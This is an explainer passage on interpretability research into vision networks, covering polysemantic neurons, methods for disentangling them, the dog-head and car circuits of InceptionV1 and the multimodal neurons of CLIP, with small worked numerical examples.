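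Cadena and colleagues also warn against maximising a whole channel, as *Feature Visualization* did for most of its images, because this tends to make a shape detector look like a texture detector. For example, one VGG-19 neuron needs a circular pattern at the top right with rays pointing to the bottom left, but an image optimised for its channel looks like a field of slanted edges. This matters for the fur neuron because the method favours conclusions like "mostly fur". The spoon is again useful evidence because it comes from a photograph rather than an optimised image.

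### Cats, foxes and cars

Neuron 55 in layer mixed4e, usually written 4e:55, is the polysemantic neuron from the opening section. Images generated for it with the diversity term show cats and foxes, but also cars.

Olah and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the neuron responds to a property shared by cats and cars, because its images show whiskers and furry legs. Neither detail would help activate a neuron for sleekness, for example. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* adds that enough different images generated for a sleekness neuron should also show other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. According to the article, experiments of this kind have produced only cats and cars.

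The absence of snakes and ferrets is weaker evidence than the whiskers, because a search over a limited number of images can easily miss something. Even if sleekness is ruled out, 4e:55 could still be detecting a shared property that nobody has thought of. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) describe a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to toy windmills and dog ears. It looks as mixed as 4e:55, but they think it detects triangular shapes, which both have. A similar explanation for 4e:55 would require a pattern shared by cat faces, cat legs and car fronts, which the details in the optimised images make unlikely.

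Even if we knew everything that makes a neuron fire, we would still have to decide which of those things belong together. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction between multifaceted and polysemantic neurons in language models. They give the example of a multifaceted neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons, and a polysemantic one that fires for dice and poetry. They concede that this is "currently a subjective definition" and leave a formal one to future work.

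Some cases are easy to classify, such as the hypothetical apple neuron in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), which fires for green, yellow and red apples, whole or cut in half. Others depend on whether one goes by appearance or by meaning. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* reports that many neurons in layer mixed4e respond to several concepts that usually look alike, such as satellite dishes and sombreros, or turtle shells and fretted instruments. A neuron for dishes and sombreros responds to one concept by appearance, a wide round object with a raised or hollow middle, but to two by meaning. Cat faces and cat legs are the reverse case, since they look quite different but come from the same animal.

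In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) treat polysemantic neurons as a special case of multifaceted ones, as Olah and colleagues do in their glossary. On this usage, 4e:55 is both polysemantic and multifaceted, but someone still has to judge whether its features are unrelated.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a stricter definition. A neuron is polysemantic if inputs from two distinct concepts both activate it strongly, and if changing those activations affects the network's behaviour for both concepts. The second condition excludes responses that later layers don't use. To test it for 4e:55, one would suppress the neuron and check whether the network gets worse at recognising both cats and cars. The definition includes no test for whether two concepts are distinct, so it would not determine whether responding to both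 satellite dishes and sombreros makes a neuron polysemantic.

### Splitting a neuron by its top images

If a neuron has several meanings, its top photographs should fall into groups. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, used such groups to replace a neuron with several directions. They studied a late layer of Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1. The layer has 2,048 channels. For each neuron, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and averaged each channel over all positions, so that every photograph became a list of 2,048 numbers. They first clustered the photographs by merging those whose lists were closer than a chosen threshold, which set the number of groups. They then used k-means to assign the photographs to that many groups, which made outliers easy to remove. Each group's concept vector is the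 mean of its lists, scaled to length 1.

The method split neuron 35 into an apple vector and a sports vector. It discarded another group, three photographs dominated by nets, because the group had fewer than five members. The optimised image for the neuron itself was uninterpretable. The image for the apple vector had round shapes with a hollow for the stem, and the image for the sports vector had large green squares like playing fields. "Sports" may therefore be too broad a name for what that vector detects.

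Neuron 1 shows that the boundary between facets and unrelated meanings can depend on the method's threshold. The neuron fires for underwater scenes, and the method divided its photographs into general scenes, such as coral, and scuba divers. With a higher threshold, the two groups merged. O'Mahony and colleagues suspected that the groups were facets, and suggested that concepts may vary continuously instead of coming in separate units.

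They also tested the concept vectors on eight people, three of them experts in the field. The participants always picked out the one photograph that belonged to a different vector, and they agreed with the suggested labels 97% of the time. This shows that the groups make sense to people. The test had few participants and covered only the first eight neurons, so it is weak evidence of how often the method fails.

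The main weakness is that the lists describe the whole photograph, including things that do not affect the neuron. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of a neuron for vegetation on the horizon. Its photographs also contain aeroplanes or boats, which change the activations of other neurons and push similar photographs apart. Their method, PURE, therefore clusters photographs by which neurons in the layer below drove the response. The contribution of lower neuron i is

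rᵢ = hᵢ · ∂a/∂hᵢ

When an active neuron computes a weighted sum, each lower neuron contributes wᵢhᵢ, the weight times the lower neuron's activation. Suppose one lower neuron detects hair and another detects the lines of a maze. A photograph of a dog might give contributions of (5, 0) and one of a maze (0, 5). Both photographs activate the upper neuron equally, but through different lower neurons. An aeroplane in the background adds nothing if the weight from the aeroplane detector is zero.

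Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the second-to-last layer of three ResNets, again with 100 photographs per neuron. PURE separated hairy dogs from mazes, lipstick from boars, and printed letters from orcas. To score the groups, they cropped each photograph to the part relevant to the neuron's activation and used CLIP, a network that relates pictures to text, to compare the crops. With PURE, crops within a group were more alike, and crops in different groups less alike, than with clustering by activations. PURE did almost as well as clustering the crops with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels.

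The windmill neuron shows a flaw in the score. CLIP put windmills and dogs in separate groups, although the neuron apparently responds to the same triangles in both, so a method that correctly kept them together would lose points. Dreyer and colleagues themselves ask whether the aim should be to separate what looks different or what the network treats differently.

The two studies also differ on how common polysemantic neurons seem to be. O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they analysed. In ResNet-50, Dreyer and colleagues found that splitting gave a large improvement for only a few hundred of 2,048 neurons, and they thought most neurons had a single meaning. The studies used different networks, but they also used different standards for splitting a neuron, and a low threshold can split one that another measure would leave whole.

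PURE groups photographs but leaves the network unchanged, so it creates no new neuron to optimise an image for. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, built such neurons. Channel 1660 of a ResNet-50 fires for digital clocks and cauliflowers. They gave one new channel all the original weights except those important mainly for cauliflowers, and another all except those important mainly for clocks. A third channel contains the weights that both copies share, and subtracting it from the sum of the other two restores the original activation. The optimised image for the original channel mixed clock parts with cauliflower patterns. The images for the new channels mostly separated them, though faint traces of cauliflower remained in the clock image.

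Hesse and colleagues repeated this for every channel in the layer that met their criterion. For photographs of a given class, the matching new channel averaged 114% or 125% of the original activation, and the other averaged −9% or −21%. But their method needs class labels and handles only two concepts at a time.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes both limits. It clusters contributions much as PURE does, but with an algorithm that determines the number of groups from the data. Each group gets its own subunit, and each of the neuron's weights goes to the subunits for which it matters most, or is shared equally if none stands out. The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so the subunits' outputs add up to the neuron's original total.

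In DINOv2, this raised a score for the similarity of each unit's top images from 36.2 to 64.9. The best sparse autoencoder, an added network that learns sparse features, reached 56.9. Replacing the network's activations with the autoencoder's approximation of them lowered classification accuracy from 84.3% to 82.9%, whereas DUNE left accuracy unchanged. When three models that process images and text judged the top images instead, DUNE came second to a matrix factorisation that reproduced the original activations much less exactly.

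The exact sum is useful in practice, but it is not evidence that the subunits are the neuron's real parts, because dividing the weights at random would also preserve it. In a more informative experiment, Bağcı and colleagues suppressed the subunits linked to an object, such as a cake, in a model that captions images. They could remove the object from the caption while keeping more of the rest than when they suppressed whole neurons or sparse features. One drawback is that subunits are harder to interpret than sparse features, because they are seldom exactly zero and can be negative. Subunits from different neurons may also duplicate one another.

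None of these methods distinguishes facets from unrelated meanings. If knives and forks drive a cutlery neuron through different neurons in lower layers, PURE and DUNE will separate them just as they would separate cats from cars. Clustering by contributions finds different causes, so a person still has to judge whether those causes share a meaning.

### Neurons or directions

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took 4e:55 as a sign that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network. One alternative is a direction, such as the sum of the mosaic and black-and-white neurons, whose visualisation was a black-and-white mosaic. They compared adding neurons to arithmetic with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in some language models. Adding and subtracting these lists can give the list for a related word.

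The mosaic shows that one image can excite both neurons, but not that the network uses their sum. A plain sum behaves like the union neuron in the opening section's table, so we would expect an image with both properties whether or not any later neuron combines them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert said they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions, or whether especially meaningful ones exist.

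If directions matter more than neurons, then neurons may be no easier to interpret than any other direction. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons in vision networks did not seem more interpretable than random combinations of neurons, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts. But Bau, Zhou and colleagues later found that interpretability fell when they rotated the space of activations, replacing the neurons with an equal number of mixtures (summarised in *Making Sense of CNNs*, 2020). A rotation loses no information, so the drop suggests that the neurons' own directions are special.

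It is plausible that neurons should be more interpretable than random directions, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Two concepts that share a neuron can therefore interfere with each other, so training should tend to keep them apart. The two results also conflict less than they seem to. Similar photographs produce similar activations throughout a layer, so the top photographs for a random direction will often have something in common, and a person asked only whether they look meaningful may well say yes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions were often interpretable, but less often than neurons, which fits both results.

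Gurnee and colleagues judged directions in language models by how well they predict a concept rather than by whether they look meaningful. They tried to detect compound words such as "social security" from one number, either a single neuron's activation or a random mixture of all the activations in a layer. The 50 best neurons predicted the words better than the 50 best mixtures, averaged over five random sets. They also note that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because a network could have no more concepts than neurons and still store them in directions that don't line up with single neurons. So we can't tell from 4e:55 alone whether InceptionV1 has run out of neurons. The car signal spread over dog neurons is more direct evidence.

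Random directions are also a weak baseline for judging neurons, which do less well against directions chosen for a reason. In the tests of DINOv2 by Bağcı and colleagues, the original units scored 36.2 for the similarity of their top images. The directions in which activations vary most scored slightly lower, at 33.0, but the best sparse features scored much higher. DINOv2 is a transformer, so its units may not behave like the channels of InceptionV1. Still, *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a general shift in the field from single neurons to directions and to manifolds, which are curved surfaces in the space of activations.

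Black and colleagues note that in superposition, where directions cannot all be at right angles, some directions will respond to more than one concept. They also found that a direction's effect can change with its strength. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, h − 1). It outputs 0 at h = 0.8 and 0.6 at h = 1.6, so doubling the activation turns the neuron on. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar in one layer of InceptionV1, the network classified the photograph as a cheetah, although the direction of the activations had not changed. They propose dividing the space of activations into regions within which the same later neurons are active. Inside such a region the network is linear, and a direction should keep its meaning at any strength.

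## Dog-head and car neurons traced through their weights

An optimised image shows what can excite a neuron, but not how the network computes the response. The neuron's incoming weights are more direct evidence of that computation, and reading them requires neither photographs nor a search. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues used pictures of connected neurons in InceptionV1 to interpret the weights between them. They described a dog-head neuron that combines left-facing and right-facing heads, and a car neuron that responds to windows above wheels.

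They offered these cases to support three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that the basic units of a network are meaningful directions, often single neurons. The second is that weights connect these units into circuits that people can understand. The third is that similar units and circuits form in different networks.

### Reading a grid of weights

In a convolutional network, a whole grid of weights usually connects two neurons, because the later neuron takes input from several neighbouring positions. With a 5-by-5 grid, the activation of neuron j at position (x, y) is

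a_j(x, y) = max(0, c_j + Σ_i Σ_{u,v} W_ij(u, v) · h_i(x + u, y + v))

Here h_i is the activation of neuron i in the previous layer, c_j is the bias, and u and v run from −2 to 2. W_ij is the grid of weights from neuron i to neuron j, which shows where neuron i's pattern excites or inhibits neuron j. A positive weight in the top row means that the pattern excites neuron j when it appears slightly above the centre, and a negative weight there means that it inhibits neuron j.

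Curve detectors in layer mixed3b respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. The weights from a simpler, earlier curve detector are positive along a curve if the two detectors have the same orientation, and negative along it if their orientations are opposite. If the earlier detector is slightly rotated, its weights are often larger on the side of the curve that it fits better. The pattern of weights also rotates with the later neuron's preferred orientation. This regularity would be hard to explain if the neurons detected something other than curves.

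The grids involve a simplification. In the part of InceptionV1 that contains the curve detectors, a 1-by-1 convolution first compresses the channels into a smaller number of intermediate ones, and a 5-by-5 convolution then takes these as input. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together:

W_ij(u, v) = Σ_k U_ik · V_kj(u, v)

where U_ik is the weight from neuron i to intermediate channel k, and V_kj is the grid from that channel to neuron j. This ignores the ReLU between the two steps. When an intermediate channel has a negative total, the real network passes on zero, but the multiplied grid still counts the channel's contribution.

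Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves:

1. Images optimised for the neurons reliably contain curves.
2. Photographs that activate a neuron strongly contain curves in the expected orientation, and those that activate it moderately tend to contain imperfect or slightly rotated curves.
3. The neurons respond as expected to drawn curves with various orientations, curvatures and backgrounds, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
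4. When someone gradually rotates a photograph that activates one neuron, that neuron stops firing and the one for the next orientation starts.
5. The weights into the neurons amount to a procedure for detecting curves.
6. Later neurons use the curve detectors to detect shapes that contain curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. When the team set all the weights by hand according to their understanding of the circuit, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

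Writing the weights by hand is the most demanding of these tests, because it would have failed if the team had misunderstood a large part of the circuit. Olah and colleagues concede that some rare kind of image might still activate the neurons for another reason. They also found many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

Several of these tests take much more work for complex concepts. Testing a dog-head neuron on artificial images, for example, requires a three-dimensional model of a dog. The evidence for the dog-head and car neurons therefore comes mostly from optimised images, photographs and weights.

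### Dog heads facing left and right

InceptionV1 has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog, and many of its neurons respond to parts of dogs. One of them fires for dog heads in any pose. Its optimised image has a geometry that no real head could have, but the photographs that activate it do show dog heads.

Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 detects dog heads through two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, and the final neurons receive excitation from both, so they fire for heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". They were somewhat surprised that training had produced it, because it would have been easier to build a neuron with positive weights from detectors of eyes, fur and snouts at every position. That neuron would also fire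 for heads facing either way, but it would fire for a jumble with the snout above the eyes too.

The grids of weights support this account because the weights depend on position. Some neurons in the pathways respond to a head with a neck, and the head excites them only if the head is on the correct side. In a jumble detector, the weights would be similar on both sides. Where the pathways join, the areas of positive weight extend from the centre of the grid in different directions for the two orientations, so the snout can end up at the same point whichever way the dog faces.

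A small example, with invented numbers, shows what the inhibition does. Let L and R be the activations of a left-facing and a right-facing neuron, and suppose that their counterparts in the next layer compute

L′ = max(0, L − R/2) and R′ = max(0, R − L/2)

An ambiguous head might give L = 1 and R = 0.6. One such step changes these values to 0.7 and 0.1, and a second changes them to 0.65 and 0. A neuron that adds the two results then responds only to the evidence for a left-facing head. If L and R both start at 1, they fall to 0.5 and then 0.25, so their sum is 0.5. A clear left-facing head, with L = 1 and R = 0, gives a sum of 1.

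The final neuron in this example therefore fires more strongly for either orientation alone than for both together. An exclusive or (XOR) is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, so a perfect XOR neuron would give 0 when both orientations are present. Olah and colleagues say only that their circuit has some XOR-like properties. The conflict is local because each grid covers only a few positions, so the signals from two dogs facing each other from opposite corners of a photograph need not cancel out.

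Detectors for parts of heads also influence the later head neurons without going through the left and right pathways, which weakens the contrast with a jumble detector. Olah and colleagues mention these connections but do not say how strong they are. If they are strong, a jumble of eyes, fur and snout may activate the final neuron after all. Showing the network photographs of dog heads with their parts rearranged would help settle this. Olah and colleagues planned to test their account by editing the weights.

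### Windows above wheels

The car neuron is in layer mixed4c. Its weight grids have positive weights for windows near the top and wheels near the bottom. It combines different parts of one object, unlike the dog-head neuron, which accepts alternatives.

Two invented neurons show how detecting an arrangement of parts differs from detecting a jumble of them. Each has a bias of −1 and weight grids with only two positions, top and bottom. The arranged neuron has weights of 1 for windows at the top and for wheels at the bottom, and weights of −1 for windows at the bottom and for wheels at the top. The jumble neuron has a weight of 1 for each part in each position.

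| Picture | Arranged neuron | Jumble neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Windows above wheels | 1 | 1 |
| Wheels above windows | 0 | 1 |
| Windows above windows | 0 | 1 |
| Windows at the top only | 0 | 0 |

The jumble neuron fires even for two rows of windows without wheels, because it responds only to the number of parts. The grids directly show how the two neurons differ, though an optimised image may not.

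However, the grids do not show whether a neuron needs both parts, because that also depends on its bias, as in the opening section's example. To tell whether the car neuron is a true conjunction, we would need to know its bias and the usual strength of its inputs, or its response to each part alone. Olah and colleagues report that InceptionV1 contains circuits for AND, OR and XOR, but they do not give these measurements for the car neuron. Their evidence that the neuron depends on the arrangement of its parts is therefore stronger than their evidence that it requires all of them.

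### The car signal in dog neurons

The car neuron in mixed4c connects to several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs, though one might expect that layer to have its own, perhaps more precise, car neuron. This is the example of superposition from the opening section. Sharing neurons does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

To see why, let d and c be the directions for dogs and cars in the layer with the mixed neurons, both of length 1, with d · c = 0.3. If the picture contains a dog with strength s_d and a car with strength s_c, the activations are s_d d + s_c c. A later neuron that uses d as its weights gets the total

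d · (s_d d + s_c c) = s_d + 0.3 s_c

If this neuron has a bias of −0.3, it outputs 0 for a car alone and 0.7 for a dog alone. With both present, it outputs 1.0, so the car makes the dog signal look stronger than it is. The error grows with the number of concepts present. Five other concepts, each overlapping with d by 0.3, would together produce an output of 1.2 without any dog. So superposition works best when each picture contains only a few of the concepts that share neurons.

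This makes it unlikely that every concept has its own neuron in every layer. In mixed4c, a researcher can follow the weights to and from a single car neuron. One layer later, the car signal is a direction across several neurons that each also carry something else. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. The same difficulty affects neuron 4e:55, which fires for cats and cars.

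The network detects cars separately in an earlier layer before mixing them with dogs in a later one, so the mixing does not come from an inability to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues therefore regard such mixtures as deliberate "in some sense". However, they did not show a later neuron that separates the car signal from the dog signal again, so the dog neurons could be using the car input for something else, such as information about the setting.

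Cammarata, one of the original team, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He blames architectural problems that made the later layers "overflow", made worse by weak tools for interpreting them. In the 2020 project, the team found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He reports that with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

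The two explanations overlap, because an overflowing layer is also short of room. They differ mainly on whether the network's choice of concepts to combine is arbitrary. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. This contradicts the earlier argument from whiskers and furry legs. Simple drawings of V shapes, without fur or metal, would be a good test. The report also quotes sceptics, including Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch.

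A neuron with several meanings may also cause less confusion than a list of its meanings suggests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons in language models contribute to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

### Objections to the circuits

Some researchers doubt that vision networks detect objects at all, and think they rely on texture and local patterns. A texture detector is easy to mistake for an object detector. The supposed dog-head neuron in the previous section, for example, turned out to respond mostly to fur. Olah and colleagues note that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that happens to fire for the object. The weights make the difference more concrete, because a texture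 detector would not depend on wheels being below windows, or on a head being on a particular side of a neck. But a wheel is itself a local part, and a few parts in roughly the right places are still much less than a whole car. The existence of such neurons also does not show how much the network's final answer depends on them, since the network could still classify many photographs mainly by texture.

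Another objection is that circuit diagrams usually show only the strongest connections, although weak ones can add up. If every input is 1, 200 weights of 0.02 contribute 4 in total, while five weights of 0.5 contribute 2.5. For the curve detectors, the handwritten weights are good evidence against this objection, because they reproduced much of the behaviour without the unexplained connections. Olah and colleagues report no similar reconstruction of the dog-head or car circuit.

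"Zoom In" also chose its examples because they were illustrative, so they are weak evidence of how much of InceptionV1 people could understand in the same way. The paper argues that a claim about a small circuit can be proved wrong, since anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. It accepts that such claims cover far less than the behaviour of the whole network. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it does not show that the chosen circuits are representative.

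The evidence that other networks contain the same circuits is weaker still, and Olah and colleagues call it anecdotal. They found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine patterns, in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet. Such boundaries often occur where a sharp object stands against a blurred background. These are simple features, and finding them in another network does not show that the weights between them are alike. Comparing activations could also mislead, because a fur detector in one network may respond to many of the same images as a dog-body detector in another. If circuits differ between networks, researchers could still study them, but would have to focus on a few important models.

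### From hand-drawn to automatic circuits

Polysemantic neurons made it hard to extend this work beyond the clearest cases. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the network's first five layers of interest with sparse autoencoders. These approximate the activations x of a layer as

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

where b is a constant, each d_i is a direction, and f_i(x) is the activation of sparse feature i. Training penalises the total activation, so only a few features should be active at once.

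Some curve orientations had no neuron that detected them. Gorton tested the sparse features on drawn curves and found features for several of these orientations. One neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one for both. When Gorton increased the penalty, the feature for both became weaker and the other two stronger, which suggests that the feature for both was partly an error of the autoencoder. Another neuron, which detected boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one.

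Gorton presented these as examples in a very early report, not as a systematic test. InceptionV1 divides its layers into branches with different grid sizes, and Gorton had trained some of the autoencoders on a single branch, wrongly expecting each feature to stay within it. In a later experiment on mixed3b, even the features most concentrated in the 5-by-5 branch had only about 80% of their positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) adds examples of superposition across layers. Tracing a circuit through one branch or one layer at a time can therefore miss part of a feature.

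Other researchers have automated the search for the connections themselves. Kwon, Lee and Choi, in *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), start from a single picture and choose neurons whose activation for it is in the top 1% across all pictures. From each of these they follow connections to the next layer that pass two tests. First, setting the earlier neuron to zero must substantially reduce the activation of the later one. Second, the two neurons must share enough of their top images, which Kwon and colleagues measure as

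S = |T₁ ∩ T₂| / |T₁|

where T₁ and T₂ are the sets of images that most activate the earlier and the later neuron. The procedure repeats until no connection passes. For one picture of a scoreboard it found 17 circuits, including circuits for the sky, flags and a clock.

Removing all the neurons in these circuits lowered the average class score of a ResNet-50 from 17.17 to 6.41. Removing the same number of neurons from outside the circuits lowered it only to 16.12, and removing random neurons lowered it to 15.66, so the circuits contain neurons that matter for the class score. In a study with 33 people, more than 90% found the connections appropriate.

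But the two tests are poorly suited to finding composition. A neuron for wheels and a neuron for cars may share few top images, even if the car neuron depends on the wheel neuron. The second test therefore favours chains in which one concept persists, such as increasingly specific blue patterns for a peacock. Kwon and colleagues also set negative effects to zero in the first test, which removes the inhibition that is central to the dog-head circuit.

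In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) work in the opposite direction, from a class neuron down to earlier layers. They describe each neuron by the 50 image patches that activate it most, and look for the neurons in the layer below whose removal would change that set most. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimate each neuron's influence from gradients and usually keep the top 16. Because one neuron can have several meanings, they cluster its patches and then group neurons that share a cluster. The circuit connects these groups instead of single neurons.

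Switching off the selected neurons in one late layer of GoogLeNet reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. The method also showed that many pictures a ResNet-50 mistook for bees strongly activated groups of neurons for pink petals and green backgrounds. When Cao and colleagues switched off those neurons, the network no longer classified the pictures as bees. A circuit for a class can therefore combine parts of an object with things that often surround it. However, the patches all come from pictures that the network assigns to one class, so the method may show only the part of a polysemantic neuron's behaviour that matters for that class.

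Both methods follow neurons, but in a vision transformer information can easily skip layers. Each part of the network adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and all later parts take their input from it. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for important connections between parts. Its method, Vi-CD, uses pairs of pictures, one with the object and one in which a program has removed it and filled in the background. For each connection in turn, Vi-CD replaces its signal from the first picture with its signal from the second. If the score for the correct class hardly changes, Vi-CD leaves the connection out of the circuit.

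In a transformer trained on ImageNet, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the chosen class. They were about ten times smaller than equally accurate circuits from the best competing method. Circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many connections, while those for a corgi and a revolver shared few. Żukowska and colleagues also used circuits to defend against attacks in which misleading text on a picture changes the predicted class. For large text, weakening the relevant circuit reduced the attack's success rate from 39.1% to 2.8%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%.

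Repeated searches for the same class, using different pictures, found circuits that only partly overlapped. The number of connections shared by two circuits, divided by the number found in at least one of them, was 0.6 to 0.8. Żukowska and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has several partly redundant routes to the same answer. The partial overlap also means that a connection missing from one circuit may still contribute to recognising the class.

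These circuits also reveal less about composition because their parts are attention heads, which move information between image patches, and blocks containing many neurons. A connection between two parts shows where information about a corgi travels, but not whether that information concerns ears, fur or the whole dog. Żukowska and colleagues suggest combining their method with an analysis of the neurons involved. That would restore the detail of the hand-drawn circuits, where every connection linked two recognisable patterns.

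Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had shifted from fully explaining the mechanisms of networks to work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

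## CLIP neurons that respond to photographs, drawings and words

Most of the neurons described so far come from networks trained to classify photographs. That training does little to make a shop neuron fire for a sketch of a shop or for the word "shop". CLIP was instead trained on pictures and their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that fire for photographs of something, drawings of it and its written name.

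OpenAI announced CLIP in January 2021. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The two embeddings have the same length, so we can compare a picture's with a caption's by cosine similarity. Training on pictures from the internet made this similarity high for a picture and its own caption, and low for a picture and another picture's caption. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one most similar to the photograph.

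Goh and colleagues studied CLIP's image network. When they write that a neuron responds to text, they mean words in the picture, such as those on a sign. Most of their results come from the about 2,560 neurons in the last convolutional layer of RN50-x4, a mid-sized version of CLIP.

### Spider-Man and Halle Berry

Neuron 244 in RN50-x4 fires for people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of the character, real spiders and the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared it with a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects people, which fires for photographs of faces but not noticeably for drawn faces or text.

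Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, had reported something similar in people. They recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. One neuron in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the letters of her name. It did not fire for other people dressed as Catwoman. Another recording showed responses to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. It also showed a response to the words "Sydney Opera" but not to "Eiffel Tower", which would not be explained by the buildings looking somewhat alike.

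Such responses to names were rare. Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from 993 units, where a unit is one neuron or a few that the electrode cannot separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. Only eight responded to both an individual and the written name. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) found a higher share in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*. Of the 314 units that responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, 86 also responded to that picture's written name. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron that fires for the smell of bananas as well as for a picture of a banana and the word "banana".

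Researchers can run millions of images through CLIP, but a session with a patient lasted about half an hour and included around 90 pictures. A cell that fired only for Halle Berry in a session might therefore also have fired for many things the patient wasn't shown. Quian Quiroga and colleagues made the same point, arguing that finding an effective picture so quickly suggests that each cell responds to more than one class of images.

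### Asking for one facet at a time

Ordinary feature visualisation tends to merge the facets of these neurons or show only one. Researchers can reveal more by starting from averaged photographs or rewarding variety within a batch, but neither technique lets them choose which facet to show. Goh and colleagues therefore developed faceted feature visualisation, which steers the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces, text, logos or architecture.

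The researcher first collects pictures of the theme and trains a linear probe on them. The probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation in a lower layer by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights, w, until pictures of the theme get a higher total than ordinary pictures. For the face theme, Goh and colleagues used two collections of portraits. The computer then looks for the image x that maximises

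f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the list of activations in the lower layer, and f is the rest of the network up to the chosen neuron, so the first term is the neuron's activation. The gradient ∇f(g(x)) gives, for each lower unit, how fast the neuron's activation would rise as that unit became more active. The sign ⊙ multiplies the activations and gradients entry by entry, and each product estimates a lower unit's contribution. PURE later used the same estimate to group photographs. Multiplying by wᵀ adds up these contributions, with large weights for units typical of the theme, so the second term is large when the neuron fires because of things that belong to the theme.

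A simpler objective would be f(g(x)) + wᵀg(x), which rewards the neuron's activation and the theme separately. To see the problem with this, suppose, using invented numbers, that the lower layer has units for faces, text and blurred backgrounds. The neuron adds the first two, so f = g₁ + g₂ and its gradient is (1, 1, 0). Portraits often have blurred backgrounds, so the face probe might have weights w = (1, 0, 3).

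| Content of the image | g | f | f + wᵀg | f + wᵀ(g ⊙ ∇f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Text | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred background | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The neuron's activation alone does not favour faces over text. The simpler objective scores a blurred background highest, even though the neuron does not fire for it. The last column multiplies the background's weight of 3 by a gradient of zero, which filters it out, so faces score highest. Goh and colleagues reported that their objective gave far better images than the simpler one, and they believed this filtering was the reason. They also improved the older diversity term by comparing these products instead of the plain activations.

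The filter can let through a facet that matters little to the neuron. Suppose the neuron gives the face unit a weight of only 0.1, so that f = 0.1g₁ + g₂. If the probe's weight for faces is 20, an image of faces scores 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 and an image of text scores 1. The computer would draw faces although the neuron barely responds to them, so it makes sense to report the neuron's activation for the finished image as well. The gradient also describes only small changes to the current image. If a unit matters only in combination with something that the image does not yet contain, its gradient can be zero, in which case the filter removes it.

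The team learned something new from feature visualisation when the image for a South African neuron contained the word "Imbewu", which turned out to be the name of a South African television drama. A regulariser could not have supplied that word. However, the team found it hard to make feature visualisation work on the largest CLIP models and did not know why.

### From weak to strong activations

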